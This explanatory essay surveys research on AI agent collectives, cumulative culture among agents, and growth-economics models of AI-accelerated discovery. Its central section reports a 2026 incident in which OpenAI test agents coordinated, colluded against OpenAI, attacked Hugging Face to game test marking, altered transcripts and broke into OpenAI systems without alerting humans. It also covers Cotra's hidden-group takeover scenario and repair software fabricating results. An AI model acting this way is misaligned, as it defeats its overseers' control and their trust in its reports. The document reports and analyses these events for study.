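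This is good evidence that the laboratory built on its own earlier work, because only its access to that work changed, and it could read human papers in both cases. A lucky run is unlikely to explain the result, since three more runs with the archive averaged 77.4%. Choosing the highest of many scores on the same 500 problems inflates the result somewhat. But the best method also worked on problems the laboratory had not been trying to solve, raising GPT-4o mini's score on medical licensing questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. On graduate-level science questions, the average score of five models fell slightly with it.

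The discoveries were modest. The best method has the model reason along several paths and use its confidence in each to choose an answer. This resembles techniques that people had already published, and Schmidgall and Moor describe their better methods as mainly variations on existing ones.

Selection was the weakest part of the system. Some papers reported results that did not match the experiments. When code failed, the repair software sometimes deleted the core of the method, or made the program print realistic numbers that no experiment had produced. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the scoring of drafts encouraged this by favouring papers with impressive results. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figure. Without such checks, an invented result could reach every later reader of an archive.

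Three laboratories sharing an archive progressed faster than a single laboratory. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23, and their best method reached 79.8%. They also cost $280 instead of $92 and sometimes tested similar ideas. If each of the three had written seven papers by that point, they had written 21 in total, only two fewer than the single laboratory, so sharing mainly saved time rather than work.

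More recent systems keep better records. *Agora* (2026) describes a run of nearly 12 days in which 13 coding agents stored their work in Git, a program that developers use to track changes. For each contribution, the agents named the earlier ones it built on, so a newcomer could trace where a result came from. The agents had to assemble a working language model from parts of existing models without training it on any data, and the paper reports a method they found for this. In *AutoScientists* (2026), every agent can see all the results, including failures, and some agents search the log for untried directions.

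*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where agents can reuse one another's solutions and failed attempts. Software scores each new solution. This avoids the main problem with AgentRxiv, where agents could gain by inventing their own scores. Like the small teams in the previous section, the platform only works for problems that software can score.

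### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, examines what agents pass on when they have no assigned research goal. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid and must find food to survive. They can talk to neighbours, give or steal energy, have offspring and leave written notes. No agent lives more than 100 turns, but a note can last the whole run of up to 3,000 turns.

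The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. In the standard version, agents could read and edit the notes they came across. In another version, they could write notes but never see any. The table compares the averages for these two versions.

| | Notes visible | Notes invisible |
|---|---|---|
| How long the population lasted | 1,671 turns | 2,251 turns |
| Notes written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
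| Share of notes rated highly novel | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| Complexity of the notes' language | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Agents built on earlier notes when they could see them. The longest chain in a run, with each note drawing on an earlier one, averaged 175 notes, but chains stayed short when notes were invisible. Agents who could see notes kept shared lists of food locations and wrote plans for sharing energy. In one run, some agents ordered everyone to report to a "command hub", and others replied with manifestos for freedom.

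The researchers conclude that cumulative culture can arise among AI agents. Their evidence for inheritance is good, but the evidence for improvement is much weaker. Populations that could not read notes lasted about a third longer than those that could, so there is no sign that inherited knowledge helped agents stay alive. The researchers think the extra reading made it harder for agents to decide what to do, but with only five runs of each version, the difference could be due to chance.

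The notes became more complex, but the complexity score measures features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, not usefulness. One agent created an "energy sharing portal" whose instructions told readers to use the "give" action, which had always been available to them. A language model rated each note's novelty by comparing it with earlier notes. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored highest because it came first, and most notes scored zero.

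Some notes were clearly useful. One agent left markers along a path, and others later followed them to find food. To test more directly whether agents build on earlier work, researchers could measure whether agents born late in a run find food faster than those born early, and whether any such advantage depends on being able to read the notes.

Two other versions suggest that the process can easily fail. When agents could see the last 20 turns of their own history instead of one, populations lasted only 755 turns and agents wrote fewer notes. *TerraLingua* therefore argues for storing knowledge in the environment and keeping each agent's memory short. That may apply mainly to the study's fairly small model, which had 32 billion weights. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote 9.6 notes each but neglected to gather food, and populations died out after 108 turns on average.

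### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post. By 2 February it reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). The paper also warns that the site's newness and rapid growth raise doubts about the validity of its data. The homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) claims more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Those figures imply that more than a million agents had never started a discussion.

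*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of the agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. The site's voting was also a very uneven form of selection. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. But votes select for popularity, and popular posts are not necessarily correct or useful.

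It is hard to say how much of this people steered. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site with no human users in the interaction, but many of the agents also work as somebody's assistant or coding tool, and linking an account to its human operator is optional. A post an operator dictated can look the same as one the agent came up with, so the posts alone are weak evidence of what agents would do without people.

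The conversation may also have been shallower than one would expect from the numbers. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that the activity was either largely a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange, or a kind of social behaviour very different from ours.

Votes, norms and conversation can all persist without anyone learning anything. Moltbook's agents had no shared task, so later agents had no common result to improve. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves later in 2026 did have one, which makes them a better case for studying how agents pass on knowledge.

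*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) proposes two research platforms in response to the failings of Moltbook and its surrounding software. One, Beach.science, would give more computing power to agents that make scientific progress. Progress would be a much better basis for selection than popularity, if the platform could identify it reliably.

### How similar the agents' ideas are

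A population also needs enough variety for selection to work on. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that language models provide little variety, even across models from different companies. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They also used software to score the similarity of pairs of answers, with a maximum of 1. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

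Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looked. They repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% did. Only 3.3% of those answers used weaving, so there was no second main group. The remaining answers made many rare comparisons, such as to a thief, a glacier or a candle. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

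The original study judged similarity against pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which score only about 0.11. Any two answers to the same question will score much higher because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-question pairs in the original study. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggested.

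Neither study shows whether people would do any better. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and might do so as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Metaphors are also very different from scientific hypotheses, but the pattern of one very common answer and many rare ones is relevant to a large population. Of the newer models' answers, 0.9% compared time to a book, so at that rate a thousand agents would make the comparison about nine times. A large population could therefore generate many unusual ideas, but it would lose them if it kept only what most of its members proposed.

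### Why a thousand judgements may be worth ten

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem when agents have to judge ideas. Suppose n agents each estimate how well a drug will work, and the group uses the average. If their errors are independent and each has variance σ² (the average squared error), the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/n, which becomes tiny in a large group. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is

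σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller group of independent agents, whose number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 1,000 agents are worth 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent ones. A million agents would hardly do better, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would make the 1,000 agents worth about 91 independent ones. Making agents less alike can therefore help far more than adding new ones.

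The correlation of 0.1 is only an example. The similarity scores from the metaphor studies cannot replace it, because two agents can use very similar words but make different mistakes.

The formula measures the effect of shared errors, not the number of ideas agents can produce. A thousand agents whose combined judgement is only as reliable as that of ten independent agents could still propose hundreds of different drugs. They would have more trouble choosing among them, and any archive has the same weakness if copies of one model decide what to keep.

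### Making agents less alike

Singer and Garzino Demo suggested more randomness, different instructions and different models as ways to increase variety. The metaphor studies provide some evidence on all three.

Adding randomness helped least. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method of choosing words that its inventors said would increase variety. It slightly reduced extreme repetition but left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the inventors' own data do not show min-p increasing variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

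Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the request with 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of the variety of answers more than tripled. Among answers that could be sorted by main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings.

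The poet instruction barely changed the number of ideas. A count that gives rare ideas less weight than common ones rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About twice as many answers were impossible to sort with the instruction, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good. New instructions can make agents less repetitive, but it is unclear how much they add to what a population can discover.

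Using different models does not guarantee variety either. The 15 newer models came from three companies, and four-fifths of their answers still compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original study did not test any such change.

A population might also keep its ideas varied by limiting who reads what. In TerraLingua, agents formed separate communities without being told to. On average, about 41% of a community's members read a note written within it, compared with 6% of outsiders. This resembles the partial contact that helped Derex and Boyd's human groups, but TerraLingua did not test whether the separation led to better ideas.

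## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Nobody gave them a manager, roles or rules, so they had to work out any organisation for themselves.

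The most detailed account comes from researchers at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

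### A founder, a successor and hundreds of workers

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent joined with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent skipped one line of work because the file already covered it.

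The successor started several research projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. The agents never had a single chain of command, though. The successor sent about 20% of the board's assignments at first and about 5% two days later, when other organisers had become more active.

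It also complained of "too many duplicate efforts", the same problem that Anthropic's engineers had with their semiconductor team. The agents developed rules to deal with this, which let an agent declare itself the owner of a shared file, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate for taking over, and held off making changes itself.

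The rules often worked less well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. Other agents ignored requests to wait, or overwrote one another's work.

New conventions spread unevenly. The first agent to open a personal mailbox never received a message. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently without knowing of the first, and its version caught on. After some confusion over who had posted what, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents had done so by the end of 13 July, although one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

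Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Certain experiments could end an agent's run, so recruiters looked for volunteers that had little budget left, or that had already seen an answer they were not supposed to have and expected to fail. Others persuaded one agent to take part even though it still had a very large budget. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," it reasoned. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version because it judged the risk to its task too high.

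Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several technical milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments were impossible for a lone agent because the results arrived only after the agent that ran them had stopped.

### What the evidence leaves out

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These tools made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents under investigation look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They also cannot rule out that the tools deliberately misled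 them.

The data had gaps too. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and OpenAI removed some details before publication. The investigation did not cover events after 13 July, so it left out how the agents later broke into part of OpenAI's own systems. The public has mainly OpenAI's account of that period.

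The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of what individual agents were trying to do. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, treats the record as incomplete evidence that could be biased in either direction.

### Why they cooperated

Repeated contact and reputation, the usual explanations for cooperation in game theory, do not explain why an agent would spend the last of its budget on others. The agent would soon stop running, so it had no future cooperation to protect. The agents' similarity, shared obstacle and training are better explanations.

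About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood each other's extremely short messages with almost no context, perhaps because they were so similar. Copies might also cooperate because each expects the others to make the same choice. The writer Venkatesh Rao points out in an AI-assisted essay in his newsletter Contraptions that learned habits of teamwork, general helpfulness and ordinary reciprocity could also produce this behaviour.

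The agents' shared obstacle was a set of tasks that seemed impossible. *Deviant Machines* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the discussion on the board concerned those tasks. A general way to pass them would have helped every agent stuck on one. Much of the apparent cooperation was therefore coordination among agents that already had the same goal.

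The reasons that agents gave for joining the attack support this. An AI tool classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several motives allowed for each agent. By its count, 97 wanted information about how the test was marked, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. The risky experiments are better evidence of cooperation in the strict sense, but many of the volunteers thought they had already failed and had little to lose.

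OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent. Patel says OpenAI was also training it to collaborate with other agents, and that some agents had already used a message board during training. He argues that training rewarded this because it helped them score better. Wijk and colleagues also heard from a researcher that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but did not investigate whether this caused the incident.

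Three later experiments provide some support for these explanations:

- *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced parts of the incident. Agents contacted others much more often when their instructions included a sentence saying that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this "crude evidence" about the effect of real training.
- In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), half of the agents had tasks they could not finish. One line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, and that was enough for agents to start asking for help there.
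- *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents related tasks and a shared place for notes without telling them that other agents existed. One model coordinated in 50 of 50 trials. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, it did so in only one of 50.

The last result is the most informative. Removing a routine instruction nearly eliminated the coordination, which should not have happened if a general desire to band together had caused it.

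Whatever the cause, the agents were colluding against OpenAI. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Whether it was a civilization

Patel thinks the agents formed civilizations, and he counts three. The first formed during training in May and lasted until early July. The second attacked Hugging Face. In the third, agents running a newer model found the second group's board and then took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. He compares the founder of the second group to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He says that if he met an alien species that formed hierarchies, pursued shared projects and made sacrifices for them, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization.

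Rao objects that such comparisons start with a real similarity and then add things nobody has observed. Handing over notes resembles inheritance, but it is not evidence of loyalty, ambition or a fear of death. He reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly criticised Patel for describing the agents as frustrated or excited. Rao also thinks the episode was more than an ordinary security failure. In his view, the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an independent goal.

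Simon instead compares the agents to strangers in a disaster that cuts off normal communication, who use whatever channel remains, improvise roles and rules, and disperse when the emergency ends. He prefers to call the agents a social network. His comparison fits their short time together better than Patel's does, but it is less useful for explaining what later agents inherited.

The dispute is easier to settle with the four tests for a machine civilization: lasting roles, rules that members generally follow, inherited knowledge, and survival after the loss of any one member.

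The group partly passes the test for roles. The successor took over the founder's work, and some projects had several owners in turn. But most roles lasted hours or days, and the evidence does not show that any became permanent. Simon describes the hierarchy as real but fragile, because agents often followed shared conventions but at other times fell into conflict.

It also had rules, and agents sometimes obeyed them even when the rules got in the way of their own plans. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. But the group had no reliable way to deal with agents that broke the rules. Signatures made impersonation harder but could not stop an agent from ignoring a request to hold off.

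The evidence for inheritance is the strongest. Agents reused the founder's notes, one another's tools and the mailbox convention. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing scheme. Patel's first two civilizations are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had erased the first board before the second group started. Anything that passed between them probably passed through the model's training.

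The group survived the loss of individual members, including its founder. But early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI tool had identified as the main organisers of the attack. The investigators do not know why. Activity fell sharply, but some agents continued, and another organiser was active the next day. The group passes the fourth test, which requires only that it survive the loss of one member.

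The group passed that test but still depended on people. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the agents earned nothing and used only machines that somebody else paid for. Childe's craftsmen also depended on others, who fed them, but they could train apprentices, whereas the agents relied on OpenAI to launch new members.

"Organisation" is therefore a better word than "civilization". The agents quickly developed most of the ingredients of a civilization, but kept them for less than two weeks, even counting the later group. A longer run might have produced lasting institutions, or the disputes and overwritten files might have got worse.

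### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in her own name. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was struck by the number of agents and by their cooperation, ambition and deception.

Cotra later said that within six months the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. If the company gave more and more of its work to AI, the group might eventually control the company and the development of later models. Governments and armies that depended on those models would then be vulnerable too.

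One reader replied that most of the ways AI systems could seize power would not be available within six months. Cotra's explanation that she expects only the first step by then partly answers this. Contraptions summarises criticism from the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that an attacker's ability can only be judged against the defences it faces. OpenAI had put unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards into poorly isolated systems and had not monitored them properly.

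Khlaaf's argument explains how the agents got out better than it explains why hundreds of them joined a common project. But Cotra's "50%" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon said that the infrastructure the agents took over was separate from the computers with access to the models' weights. The incident is good evidence that similar agents will collude when they share a problem, but much weaker evidence that AI systems with different aims would form an alliance.

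### What the agents discovered

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out the correct answer to any task on the test. They could have passed by submitting those answers, because OpenAI's version of the marking software did not check how the agents had found them. However, the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the software would check this.

The agents spent the next few days trying to get around it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the marking. According to ITWeb, OpenAI says none of this work improved the agents' scores. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI as calling the effort "a failed metagame".

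The mistake was understandable, since the agents' instructions said that other methods would fail. But it spread through the same messages as the useful findings, and the founder passed it on to its successor. Simon argues that a group can coordinate well while its beliefs are false and its actions unauthorised. A shared archive helps with false beliefs but can make unauthorised actions worse.

The agents did correct some mistakes. Their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The group largely abandoned this theory after other agents reported restarts when memory use was low. One agent then predicted the next restart from very little data, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Eventually, an agent built an automatic log of the restarts to distinguish between possible causes. The log seems to have revealed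 only a minor detail, but the agents were proposing explanations and testing them.

The belief about marking was harder to test because an agent stopped running after it submitted an answer, so it could not report its result. Many scientific questions are also hard to test, and a large group could spend a long time building on an untested assumption.

The attack also shows the risk of sharing news too well. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face and another had confirmed it, hundreds abandoned their other projects within hours. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. Moving so many workers so quickly could be valuable in research, but this project brought them no closer to passing. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups of people made a similar mistake.

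It is also unclear how much the organisation added to the agents' abilities, because nobody ran the same test with the same computing power but no message board. Wijk and colleagues say they could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents doing timed web research left about 17,000 edits on a disused German programming wiki. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) examined 510 groups of these agents and found no robust link between coordination and progress. But the records were incomplete, and the study couldn't rule out a substantial benefit because too few agents were known to have received an answer from others.

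Similar agents can do more useful work when people give them a better problem. The Hugging Face incident led Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, to try this. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, scientific papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, though they do not claim that all of it is correct or new. They also chose the subjects and arranged for a fresh agent to review every result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what capable agents can do within a procedure designed by people than of what agents gain by organising themselves.

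## How much faster discovery could go

Even if AI collectives stopped duplicating work and making the same mistakes, a sudden 100-fold increase in a field's research effort would probably speed up discovery by much less than 100 times, and the speedup might not last. Growth economists have an equation that describes both effects. Much of the disagreement about AI and the pace of discovery is about which numbers to use in the equation and what it leaves out.

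### The growth equation

The equation is

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, L is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. Economists care about A because ideas don't run out when people use them. As the magazine Asterisk explains, a company can double a factory's output by doubling only its physical inputs, since both halves of the larger factory can use the same ideas.

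The exponent λ measures the loss from duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%. The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, every advance lowers the growth rate that the same effort produces.

With 100 times the effort, the growth rate rises 10-fold if λ = 0.5 and about 32-fold if λ = 0.75. The value of λ for AI agents is unknown. It would be low if a million copies of a model pursued the same few ideas, and higher if they divided the work well.

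If effort then stays at its new level, the boost gradually wears off. The growth rate returns to its original level once A^β has risen by the same factor as L^λ, which happens when technology has grown by a factor of 100^(λ/β). If β/λ is 3, that factor is the cube root of 100, or about 4.6.

Suppose technology had been growing by 1.5% a year. With λ = 0.5, growth jumps to 15% a year, halves within about four and a half years and returns to 1.5% after 40 years. With λ = 0.75, it jumps to 47%, halves in less than a year and returns to 1.5% after 29 years. Most of the gain comes early. The first ten years bring as much progress as 52 years at the old rate if λ = 0.5, and as much as 73 years if λ = 0.75. By this equation, Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years is not far-fetched, provided that research depends only on effort.

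Keeping growth high would take ever more research effort. If β/λ is 3, holding growth at 15% a year requires effort to rise by about 50% a year. Human science has never sustained a rate close to that, but the AI workforces in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios grow much faster.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known estimates of research productivity come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which is also the source of the 18-fold figure for chip researchers. They divide a field's growth rate by its number of researchers, and find that the result is falling in every case they examine.

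In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen. Each researcher's contribution to growth fell by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Their version of the equation does not discount duplicated work, so their β corresponds to the ratio β/λ used here. The last column below applies the equation to their estimates to show how far technology would advance after a 100-fold rise in effort before the growth rate returned to its old level.

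| Field | β/λ | Advance before the boost wears off |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 10 billion-fold |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 3.9-fold |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 or 6.8 | 3.5-fold or 2.0-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 or 7.2 | 2.8-fold or 1.9-fold |

Chips are the easiest field in the table because chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so each advance made the next one only slightly harder. Chips now need many more researchers than they used to, and the number rose so much because demand for better chips made it worth paying for them. The 10 billion-fold figure should not be taken literally, since the equation contains no physical limits and transistors cannot shrink forever.

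Medicine has no comparable β, because its progress is measured in years of life. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas get easier to find at first and harder later, so a field that AI opened up might speed up for a while before the usual decline.

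Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They find that American firms now get more patents per unit of research input than they used to. The relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has also stayed fairly steady over four decades, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined.

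Patent counts are a poor measure of innovation, but if patents had become more trivial, their link with productivity should have weakened too, and apparently it has not. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a country of geniuses is what a slowing economy needs. But if something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, more geniuses may produce many inventions and comparatively little growth.

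### When AI does the research on AI

So far, effort has been something that people add from outside. If AI systems do the research on AI software, effort depends on the technology itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which better software only makes AI systems cheaper to run. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

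g = c A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves, even though nobody adds chips or people. If β is larger, the process fizzles out.

In the paper's example, λ exceeds β by 0.39, so the growth rate is ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings of software quality, or about a 370-fold improvement. If software quality were initially growing at a rate that would triple it each year, this would take about two years. Less than three months later, the equation gives an infinite value, so some limit it leaves out must take effect before then. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to bend the curve into an S shape, but say nobody knows when.

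*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds more feedback loops. Progress in one research sector can help the others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

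The 5% is surprising because it suggests that growth could explode even if humans still did most research outside software. But the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. Davidson and colleagues also say that bottlenecks do not change the result if task automation advances fast enough, but sceptics doubt that it will.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, examines this condition by dividing AI research into tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI systems provide more labour for the tasks they can already perform, while more capable systems reduce the share that only people can do. If software progress brought mainly efficiency, a company might have a million AI programmers waiting for the same few people to decide what to try next.

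Forethought puts the chance of sustained acceleration at roughly even for the software loop, about 65% for AI improving chip technology alone, and about 80% for AI expanding chip production alone. These are judgements backed by qualitative arguments, so the exact percentages mean little. The two loops with higher odds depend on laboratories and factories, which take longer to build than software.

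### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers at an AI company need chips as well as ideas, because they usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. With enough thought, they might choose better experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. Or extra thought may be worth little until they run the expensive experiment.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally at first, and a company then increases thinking 100-fold without buying more chips. If σ is 2.58, its effective research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, its effort less than doubles, however many AI researchers it adds, and if σ is 0, its effort doesn't rise at all.

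Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means computing power and employees can readily replace each other.

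However, the leading models also grew enormously, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

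The two estimates have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, software progress alone can become explosive when λ is larger than β, as in the simple case above. If σ is below 1, it can do so only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct data on how much computing power went to experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. The second estimate therefore treats the number of large experiments a company could run as constant, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

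More recent figures show how uncertain the assumption is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not be biased, but an error that changed over time could bias them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measures each team's progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make the test cheaper.

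Computing power for training could be a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues draw on work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that improvements in AI methods have mostly benefited very large models. In the extreme case, a better method is useless until a company can train a model big enough to exploit it. AI researchers would then accumulate methods they couldn't use until new data centres were built. Local opposition can lengthen that wait, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

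### Mathematics, software, drugs and chips

These limits affect some fields much more than others. Mathematical research is almost all thinking, so the simple growth equation should fit mathematics better than other fields. But none of these papers estimates β for mathematics. The wave of results in 2026 could be the start of a lasting acceleration, or of a boost that fades once AI systems have solved the problems within their reach.

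Ordinary software is nearly as favourable, because programmers can test most programs within minutes. Genewein and colleagues mention that the 500,000 lines of code in a program called Bun were translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This shows how quickly AI can do work whose result is easy to test, although translation is not discovery. Research on AI software is slower because the most important tests are long training runs.

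AI could speed up drug development by shortening each project or by making more projects succeed. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and eight of those go on trials. If the thinking took no time, development would still take eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast. But if better thinking also meant that three candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, the same trials would produce three times as many drugs. AI could therefore do a lot for medicine without shortening any trials, and it might reverse the falling yield per trial that Bloom and colleagues measured. Whether it can depends on how many failures better reasoning could have predicted from existing data.

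Chip manufacture is the hardest case to judge. Its low β suggests that extra effort would yield more progress there than in any other field in the table. AI systems can also do some of the design work with software alone, and Genewein and colleagues list improvements to circuits in production chips among recent achievements. However, the β estimate comes from decades when companies were building new plants as well as hiring researchers. Nothing in that period resembles a 100-fold increase in researchers with the same number of plants, so the low β may greatly overstate what thinking alone could do.

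Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar imbalance. If AI progress accelerated, they think the gains would probably come first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, games and software. Computational chemistry might produce new materials while messier fields made little progress.

### Measured effects so far

Most of the available measurements come from AI companies' own research:

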